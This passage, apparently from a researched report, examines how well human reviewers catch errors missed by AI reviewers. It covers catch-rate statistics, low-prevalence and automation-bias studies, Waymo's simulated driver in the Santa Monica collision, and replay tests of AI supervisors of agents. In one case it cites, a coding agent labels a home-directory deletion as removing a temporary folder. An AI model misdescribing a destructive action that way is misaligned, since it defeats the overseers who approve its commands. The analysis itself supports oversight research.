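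An investigator can convert κ into a conditional catch rate if the two miss rates are known. *More Accurate, Less Human* points out that κ is a rescaled covariance, the same quantity that raised the overlap in the earlier example of easy and hard errors. With a as the AI reviewer's miss rate and h as the person's, this gives

conditional catch rate = 1 − h − κ(a + h − 2ah) / 2a

For the company whose AI reviewer misses 20% of errors and whose engineers miss 12%, the results are:

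| κ | Comparable to | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 88% |
| 0.07 | People and a network in 2020 | 83% |
| 0.33 | Two people in 2020 | 66% |
| 0.55 | People and the strongest models in 2026 | 51% |
| 0.71 | The most these miss rates allow | 40% |

A κ measured on pictures can't be applied to shell commands, but the table shows roughly how much overlap affects the result. The same engineers would catch five in six of the AI reviewer's misses at the 2020 level of overlap and only half at the 2026 level.

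κ can also be badly misleading on its own because, as Klein and colleagues stress, it can't be high when one side is much more accurate than the other. For Anthropic's planted commands, κ is 0.02, which suggests almost complete independence, but the testers caught the AI reviewer's misses at well under half their usual rate. With miss rates of 11% and 86%, κ could not have exceeded 0.04 even if the testers had missed every command that the AI reviewer missed.

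For the second breast cancers, where people and the AI were similarly accurate, κ is 0.54. The two studies look very different by this measure, but in both, the rate at which people caught the cases the AI missed was just under 40% of their overall catch rate. That match is probably a coincidence, since the figure for the Swiss cancers was about 65%. But it shows that κ can differ widely when this ratio is nearly the same, so a company should publish the four counts and not just κ.

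Small samples are also a problem. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, even 400 cases leave a confidence interval about 0.2 wide. For the company above, an interval that wide would mean a range of about 14 percentage points in the conditional catch rate.

### Language models and people on the same questions

Most AI reviewers are language models, and the evidence is mixed on whether language models fail on the same cases as people. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two language models on 400 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

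People and models made similar kinds of mistake. The most common for both was to base the rule on the wrong feature, for instance by recolouring the object on the right when the rule was to recolour the odd one out. But people and models tended to make their mistakes on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. This second finding matters more to an investigator, because an engineer who is prone to the same kind of mistake as the AI reviewer can still catch its errors if she makes hers on other requests.

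Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable. This makes a second AI model an increasingly poor substitute for a human panel.

Some questions are hard for models and easy for people. In a Japanese quiz question from *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often answered "torch". A person would be a good backup for errors like this one. Other questions are hard for both. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models could both say when soup would get warmer, but both did badly when a small change of wording put the soup on a table, where it would get colder. The deletion is somewhat similar, because the command would have been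 harmless if `$HOME` had still pointed to the temporary folder.

As models improve, they also solve more of the problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, each of which three people had also tried. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people got wrong. Most of the weaker models did better on puzzles that people found easy. One of them, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three people got right and 17.8% of those that all three got wrong.

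The 72.5% is the AI's catch rate on people's misses, and it doesn't tell us people's catch rate on the AI's misses. Estimating that rate for GPT-5.6 Sol requires cases that it missed, and a strong model misses few. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 36 of 40 cases correctly. Most of the senior physicians were right on 23 of the 40, but on none of the four that the model missed. A true catch rate of 50% on the model's misses would still produce that result about one time in 16.

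All of these studies asked people to produce an answer, which is a different task from approving or rejecting someone else's. A person who couldn't work out the right command might still notice that a proposed one is wrong. She might also accept a plausible wrong answer she would never have come up with herself.

### Testing only the misses

A company that wants to measure its own conditional catch rate doesn't have to repeat Anthropic's whole study. Of the 1,053 testers in that study, 937 judged commands that the AI reviewer had blocked, and their answers don't count toward this rate. A company would need fewer testers if it first ran a large set of known errors through the AI reviewer, then showed people only the errors the reviewer missed, mixed in with ordinary requests.

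With a miss rate of 11%, about 900 planted errors would yield 100 misses. If engineers then caught 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be 13% to 29%. That is precise enough for a company to determine whether most of these misses are shared failures. Each engineer should see only a few planted errors, spread over weeks, because someone who has just found one will look harder for the next.

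The errors should resemble the incident. For the deletion, the company could write variations in which a variable no longer points where the agent's description implies, and keep those that the AI reviewer approves. It should also place some of them late in long sessions, because a test with every error among the first ten prompts would measure only how engineers review when they are fresh.

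## What working conditions do to a reviewer's catch rate

Even a company that plants errors late in long sessions may overestimate what share of errors its engineers would catch in daily work, because errors there are usually much rarer than in a test and another reviewer may already have given a verdict. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in radiology and airport security, and have begun to measure how readily people defer to incorrect AI output.

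### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

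Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar gap among radiologists doing their real jobs. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the daily work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. On average, these six missed 12% of the cancers, while the full group of 14 had missed 30% of them at work.

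In the laboratory, each of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six. An investigator with only the laboratory results might have wrongly said that a human would certainly have caught any of those seven.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, if anything, so they attribute the gap to the rarity of cancers at work. Investigators don't need to settle the cause, because they mainly want to know how much a test overstates performance at work. The small sample is a bigger problem, because with 15 misses out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate at work runs from 19% to 44%.

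*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not reliably change. But they required much more evidence before raising an alarm, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so experience probably doesn't protect a reviewer from this effect.

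The shift may be smaller at work than in these experiments. It was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that told people after every image whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which may teach people to expect nothing. An engineer gets weaker feedback of the same kind when one approved command after another runs without trouble. Small studies also reported more extreme effects than large ones, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss a larger share of lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

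Researchers do not fully agree on why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. If lapses of attention also explain what engineers miss in approval prompts, telling engineers to be more suspicious would do little for those who have stopped reading the prompts.

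Harmful commands may be about as rare at an approval prompt as cancers were in the Boston experiment. In OpenAI's snapshot, the AI reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, or about 1%. But reading a command is a different task from searching an image, so the effect of rarity could be larger or smaller.

### Planted errors in live work

Airports make testing more like real work by testing screeners on the job. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The system records each hit and miss, and at many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before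 they return to the X-ray machine.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared these scores with covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through security. Their data covered four years at one European airport and included 1,199,838 projected threats and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will find 90% of real ones.

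Some projected threats are probably too easy to spot because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A planted command can be implausible too, for example if an agent proposes to wipe a disk while correcting a spelling mistake.

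Planting errors can also make people better at finding them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding extra trials that always contained a target raised the detection rate in the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students searched for two letters but saw only one of them in the extra trials, and they got no better at finding the other. So if a company plants only dangerous deletions, the catch rate it measures may be too high even for deletions and reveal little about leaked passwords. The problem is probably smaller when errors are planted as rarely as in airports, since about a quarter of the students' trials were planted. The benefit may also be modest in other settings. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted trials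 did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Covert tests can also overstate performance. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, describes two covert testing programmes that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran at airport checkpoints. In 2015 the TSA decided that one programme's past results were unreliable and that its pass rates were probably higher than screeners' actual performance.

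Assessing one person also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener were enough to compare individuals roughly, but that decisions with consequences for a screener required more. If a company planted errors in 1% of its approval prompts, an engineer would have to answer about 10,000 prompts to see 100 errors. The company could measure its engineers' average catch rate much sooner, but it would rarely have a good estimate for the particular engineer on duty.

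### Seeing an earlier verdict

If a company keeps its AI reviewer and has a person check what it approves, the person knows that the AI has already found nothing wrong. English breast screening provides a very large comparison of this kind, although both readers are human. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and at some centres the software hides the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For women attending their first screen, they estimated how often the second reader would recall the woman for further tests:

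| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, decision hidden | Second reader recalls, decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers were more likely to raise an alarm if they could see that the first reader had raised one, but seeing a clear result made no difference. This is mildly reassuring, because when an AI reviewer misses a problem, the next person sees a clear result. It is also unsurprising, since first readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns little from a clear result. An engineer learns no more from the approval of an AI reviewer that approves 99% of requests, but might still review less carefully if they think the AI is nearly infallible.

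The comparison isn't randomised, and the centres differed in other ways. First readers recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their decision (5.09%, compared with 5.35%), even though hiding the decision could hardly have affected the first readers. The 2.3% is a share of all the women the first reader cleared, most of whom were healthy, so it could conceal a change in how often second readers found missed cancers. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when second readers worked blind and 76% when they didn't. That programme had no arbitration when readers disagreed, which may explain part of the difference from England.

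Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested what happens when the first reader may be an AI system. They used mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Four radiologists each served as second reader for every case and saw the first reader's marks on the images. The researchers chose at random whether the marks came from an AI system or another radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which.

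Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had read first, and in 13.6% when they didn't. Most corrections removed false alarms, so this difference doesn't by itself show that disclosure helps people catch an AI system's misses. Counting each breast separately, second readers corrected 193 false alarms and found 20 missed cancers.

The first readers, which included both humans and an AI system, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second readers caught 20 of those misses (38%). Sossavi and colleagues caution that readers may have been unusually alert because so many of the women had cancer. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI system had correctly marked as first reader. The net gain was only seven catches, which raised the share of cancers found from 86% to 88%.

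The earlier formula for adding a person after an AI reviewer, a × (1 − c), leaves out such reversals because it assumes that she sees only what the AI approved. If she can also overrule its refusals, the total miss rate becomes

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)d

where d is the share of the AI reviewer's catches that she undoes. A company that lets engineers override refusals should measure d as well as c.

### Deferring to the software

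Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It could have affected the engineer even if no AI reviewer had seen the request, because the coding agent described its command as removing a temporary folder. She would have had to trust her own reading of the command over that description.

People can defer to a system by following its wrong advice or by overlooking a problem that it didn't flag. Most of the recent experiments measure only the first error. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. The study didn't test whether people overlook what an AI system leaves out, which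 is the more relevant error for someone checking an AI reviewer's approvals.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. The rate was about the same under time pressure, but the consequences seem to have been worse, since the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

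The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, but the experts could make this mistake only when they had been right and the AI wrong. In those cases, they gave way more than 7% of the time. In both experiments, people also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. An engineer at a prompt usually sees the agent's description before forming a view, so she may defer more often.

People also defer more when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. An approval prompt has the same problem if approving takes one click and refusing means explaining to the agent what to do instead.

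Experts seem less prone to automation bias, at least when they do their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Of the nine that did, five used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, and three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. A count of studies can't show how much expertise helps, but it is a reason not to apply results from online workers to engineers reviewing their own projects.

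*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, not an attitude, so a company can't measure its engineers' deference by asking whether they trust the agent. It could instead plant the same dangerous command for all of them, with a misleading description for half and no description for the rest. The difference in catch rates would show the description's effect.

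### From a test to the workplace

A catch rate from realistic planted errors in live work needs little adjustment. A catch rate from a blind panel usually needs a lot, and the Boston experiment offers the most direct evidence of how much. Its radiologists caught 88% of the cancers in the laboratory and 70% at work. An investigator could apply this by assuming that people at work always catch about 80% as many errors as in a test, or that the odds of a catch always fall by about two-thirds. Both assumptions fit the experiment, but they give very different answers for other catch rates:

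| Catch rate in the test | At work, if the same proportion is lost | At work, if the odds fall equally |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 74% |
| 50% | 40% | 24% |
| 20% | 16% | 7% |

One experiment can't show which column is right, so an investigator who uses this adjustment should report both.

False alarms allow another adjustment, provided that the panel also judged decoys. If reviewers at work can recognise errors as well as the panel can but want more evidence before they refuse, then

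catch rate at work = Φ(z(catch rate in test) − z(false-alarm rate in test) + z(false-alarm rate at work))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and Φ converts it back. Suppose that half of a panel refuses the deletion, and that engineers at work refuse 3% of harmless requests. The result depends heavily on how many decoys the panel refused:

| Decoys the panel refused | Estimated catch rate at work |
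|---|---|
| 3% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 40% | 5% |

These estimates may still be too high. In the Boston experiment, the radiologists flagged 27% of the normal mammograms in the laboratory and 20% at work. From those figures, the formula predicts they would catch 83% of the cancers at work, but they caught 70%. The false-alarm rates came from only 50 normal cases, so this is a weak test of the formula. Still, it suggests that a change in how much evidence people want before flagging a case doesn't fully explain the difference between a test and real work.

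Combining every available adjustment would be a mistake. The drop from 88% to 70% already includes the effects of any fatigue and distraction the radiologists experienced at work. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions, but that may be partly because they had learned how rare such commands were, so correcting for both rarity and session length could count the same effect twice. The experiments on automation bias don't supply a correction, because their rates depend on how often the AI was wrong.

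Sometimes no numerical adjustment is defensible. If the panel saw `/home/anna` but the engineer would have seen only `$HOME`, the panel should judge the original prompt instead. If the error depended on what the engineer had meant to authorise, she might be more likely to catch it at work than any panel would be. If the panel saw no decoys, nobody can tell how suspicious the panel was.

For most other errors, the panel's catch rate is best treated as an upper limit. If only 20% of the panel stop the deletion, the engineer would probably have approved it too, because every adjustment for rarity lowers that figure. If 70% stop it, the two adjustments based on the Boston experiment give 43% and 56%, so the panel's result doesn't show whether she would have caught it.

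## Simulated human drivers and replayed agent runs

Panels and planted errors measure how people handle requests like the deletion. An investigator can also rerun the event with a different decision-maker. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, does this by putting a simulated human driver into a reconstructed crash. Researchers who study software agents restart a failed run from a saved state and change one decision. The result depends heavily on where the rerun starts and how closely the substitute resembles a real person.

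### How to simulate an attentive driver

Waymo's simulated driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and applies it to reconstructions of real fatal crashes. NIEON takes over when another road user does something that requires an emergency response, such as running a red light.

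The hardest part is deciding when the driver reacts. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that traffic often offers no clear moment from which to measure a reaction. Waymo uses a method by Engström and colleagues that treats a reaction as a change of belief. For example, the driver may start out expecting the road ahead to stay clear. Analysts mark when the first evidence against this belief appears and when that evidence has fully built up. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. Drivers react faster when it is short, and a linear formula fitted to real crashes and near-crashes converts it into a response time.

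NIEON then brakes, with its deceleration increasing at 30 m/s³ until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes just over a quarter of a second. Scanlon and colleagues took both figures from human crashes and near-crashes. They also simulated braking while swerving left or right, and discarded any swerve that went off the road or hit a fixed object.

The crashes came from ten years of police records in Chandler, Arizona. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why, which is a sensible precaution against bias. In 16 of the simulations, Waymo's software had to brake or swerve hard because of something another road user did:

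| Who was driving | Crashes prevented, out of 16 | Serious injury risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| The original drivers | 0 | none |
| NIEON | 10 | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 12 | 93% |

NIEON didn't do better than Waymo's software in any of the 16 cases, so it must also have failed to prevent the four crashes the software failed to prevent. Its conditional catch rate was 0 out of 4, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 60%.

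The sample contains only fatal crashes, so the original drivers prevented none of them. Police reported that many of the drivers involved were impaired. NIEON models a driver who is never drunk or distracted, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no human driver is so consistently attentive. As a reference reviewer, it is closer to the attentive expert than to the person on duty. Waymo can also make the model stricter by changing its response-time formula. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers.

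NIEON starts with the speed and position that Waymo's car had when the emergency began. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to separate emergency reactions from earlier caution. The comparison is therefore a fair test of braking and swerving, but it can't show what would have happened if a person had been driving all along.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner.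 She fell, walked to the side of the road and reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the car hit the girl at under 6 mph and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The announcement doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON. On this account, the collision was a shared failure, since a human driver would also have hit her.

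These speeds give a rough estimate of how much later the simulated person braked than Waymo's car, assuming both braked equally hard. Slowing from speed v to speed u at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of (v² − u²)/2a. At 8.3 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.1 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.0 metres. The simulated person therefore started braking 1.9 metres later, which is a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

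A computer could easily react a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person, but the analysts who decide when the evidence began could be wrong by the same amount. If they set that moment a quarter of a second too late, the attentive person would have done as well as Waymo's car. Waymo's announcement gives neither the starting moment nor the response time. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios for *Robot vs. human* that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

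### How the starting speed decides the answer

A more basic objection, raised by Philip Koopman in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, is that a careful driver might already have slowed down. Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. There were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. He argues that children ordinarily run out from between stopped cars at school drop-off, so a driver should be ready for it before any child is visible. NIEON can't capture this caution because it starts at whatever speed Waymo's car was going.

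Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an attentive person brakes one second after the girl comes into view. This figure is only an assumption. At 17 mph the car covers 7.6 metres in that second, then another 1.1 metres while slowing to 14 mph, so it must have been 8.7 metres from her when she appeared. Waymo's car, braking a quarter of a second sooner, would have had a response time of 0.75 seconds. With d as the distance, t as the response time and v as the starting speed,

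impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

If the value under the root is negative, the car stops in time. If vt is greater than d, the car reaches her before it brakes. Keeping the distance at 8.7 metres and changing only the starting speed gives these results:

| Speed when the girl appears | Attentive person hits her at | Waymo's car hits her at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit at that spot) | 25 mph | 24 mph |
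| 20 mph | 20 mph | 15 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A person driving 3 mph slower than Waymo's car would have stopped with about 10 centimetres to spare. The assumed response time makes only a modest difference. With a response time of half a second, the person would have had to be driving at about 13 mph to stop, and with a second and a half, 14 mph would still have been slow enough. Waymo's car needed less than half a metre more to stop, so it probably wouldn't have touched her at 16 mph either.

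These figures are rough because the published speeds are rounded and the calculation ignores swerving. The calculation also assumes the car is in the same place when the girl appears, but a driver who had slowed down earlier would have been further back, with more room to stop.

But many people might have driven faster than 17 mph. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. By the arithmetic above, someone driving at 20 mph would have hit the girl before braking.

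To decide which of these drivers to imagine, the investigator needs to know how fast people drive on that street at that time of day, not just have a better model of human reactions. She could measure their speeds with a radar gun on a few school mornings. If 30% of drivers passed the spot at 14 mph or less, 30% would be a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a typical, attentive driver would have avoided the collision.

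In the deleted folder case, the investigator also has to choose where to start the rerun. If it starts at the last approval prompt, the engineer sees a cleanup command and a reassuring note. If it starts when the agent decides to redefine `$HOME`, she might tell it to use a different variable, and the dangerous request would never reach her. Koopman goes back even further in the driving case, telling Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route.

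### The careful and competent driver

Koopman wants investigators to compare Waymo's car with a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to visible risks. He connects this standard to negligence, and writes that models like NIEON are useful but don't cover a failure to respond to a high-risk setting. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies the standard to the Santa Monica case and similarly concludes that the relevant question is how cautiously the car was driving before the girl ran out.

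United Nations rules for automated lane keeping use almost the same phrase, holding a system to what a competent and careful human driver could do to minimise the risk. They include mathematical driver models, one of them from Japan, to make this testable. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 survey, notes that NIEON brakes much like the Japanese model but times its response differently. The UN models were built for situations such as another car cutting in, and they don't specify how fast a careful driver should pass a school.

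The careful and competent driver, like the second question in *Bolitho*, is a standard for what someone should have done. NIEON predicts what an attentive person would do in the last moments before a crash, so Waymo's car could outperform it even if the car had been going too fast for the street.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is looking at the period before the girl appeared. On 28 January it opened a preliminary evaluation, described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. NHTSA also plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they obey speed limits.

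The car may have broken the speed limit just before the collision, which happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in about a second and a half. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. This is plausible, but the car could have accelerated after leaving the zone, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no earlier speed.

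The two agencies also describe the street differently. NHTSA reports that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video, describes a queue at a stop sign. Double-parked cars outside a school are a stronger warning than a queue that children may be getting out, which affects how much caution one would expect.

The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026, when it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and hadn't determined a probable cause. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November.

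### Restarting an agent's run

A software failure can be much easier to rerun than a car crash, because a computer can sometimes restore the exact situation. In a replay, the investigator returns the system to its state just before a particular step, changes one decision and lets the agent carry on.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used replay to test how well AI models diagnose the failures of other AI agents. The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. To restart a run at step 40, the program repeats the first 39 actions and checks that every response matches the original exactly. It then carries out a replacement action at step 40, and the same agent continues from there. At the end, an automatic check compares the result with the correct one, down to the cent.

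An agent may succeed the second time by luck. Canale and Soulis therefore also restarted each run from the same point with the agent's original action, as a placebo. They ran both versions five times and defined

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In the placebo condition, which replayed the agent's own actions at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though every run had originally failed. An investigator who reran a failed session once with a person in charge and saw it succeed might therefore credit the person with a success the agent could have reached by chance on its own.

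In the main test, 13 models each received the full records of 62 failed runs. They were told that the runs had failed but not why, and could change one action in each. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. The ranking means little, because no difference between two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to 47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. There were five runs that no model could repair.

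Many earlier tests asked a model to name the decisive mistake and compared its answer with a label. Canale and Soulis cite research showing that a model could score 67% to 96% on existing tests of this kind by always naming the last step. This shortcut works less well under replay. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step of every run, its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

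Replay can also show that a reasonable-looking correction would have made things worse. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven of the models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. From that point, the agent succeeded in three of five attempts with the original refund and in none with the new one.

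A different decision at any of several points may also have prevented the failure. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a supervisor could make it read the policy or correct the payment. Canale and Soulis accept either as a valid repair. Similarly, a driver could slow down near a school or brake sooner. A successful replay therefore doesn't identify the only cause, or necessarily the earliest one.

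### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures as they happened. A supervising model followed the same 62 failing runs, mixed with 25 successful ones. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action with one of its own. It could intervene only once per run, and nobody told it how the run would end.

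Four models did both tasks. These are their causal repair scores on the 62 failing runs:

| Model | After the failure | Live | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) |

So models that can explain a failure are often about as good at preventing it, but not always. GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly worse at preventing failures than at explaining them, and the confidence intervals for the other three models are wide enough to allow a moderate gap.

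GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 successful ones, but it often intervened too early. On failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent still had to use that information correctly and could make the same mistake later, so an intervention like this doesn't count as a catch.

The live test was also easier than real oversight in at least one respect. About 71% of the runs were heading for failure, whereas perhaps 1% of requests at an approval prompt are harmful. If AI supervisors, like people, miss more errors when errors are rare, their live scores would be lower in practice, and the gap between explaining failures and preventing them could be wider.

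These results are about AI models, but they are a reason to be careful with human experts too. If an engineer reads the log of the deletion and explains exactly what went wrong, she has done the first task, which is weak evidence that she could have done the second.

### Failures with more than one cause

Asking what would have happened if one decision had been different can give misleading answers when a failure has several causes. Suppose the company has two AI reviewers, a command runs if either approves it, and both approve the deletion. Replacing either reviewer with a careful engineer wouldn't have saved the folder, because the other's approval would have been enough. Someone who tested only one replacement at a time would wrongly conclude that neither reviewer was responsible.

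Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a way to handle such cases in systems made up of several AI agents, machines and human supervisors. Their method looks for the smallest set of decisions that would have to change to prevent the harm, sometimes while holding certain other facts fixed. Each decision in the set then gets a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (number of decisions changed + number of facts held fixed)

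If either of two approvals would have been enough, both have to change to save the folder, so each gets a degree of 1/2. If the company had required both reviewers to approve, a single refusal would have saved the folder, and each approval would get a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1 because they aren't shares of the blame.

Du and Chen also deal with causes that never took effect. Suppose a second script was due to delete the same folder a minute later. The folder was already gone when it ran, so Audita assigns it no responsibility. An investigator asking whether a human reviewer would have prevented the loss still has to consider that script, because refusing the first command would have saved the folder for only a minute.

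Audita can also count a failure to act as a cause. If a supervisor had a duty to stop a machine and didn't, it treats the missing order as something that could have been different. It reports separately whether each party broke a duty and whether the breach made any difference. Before naming a cause, it replays the incident without the suspected cause to check that the risk of harm falls.

According to Du and Chen, Audita made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as AI judges that read the logs. It recovered exactly the answers the researchers had planted in test cases based on public records of robot accidents. When an accident was nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, while the judges always named someone. Because the researchers planted the answers, these results are better evidence that the method works as designed than that a court would divide responsibility the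 same way.

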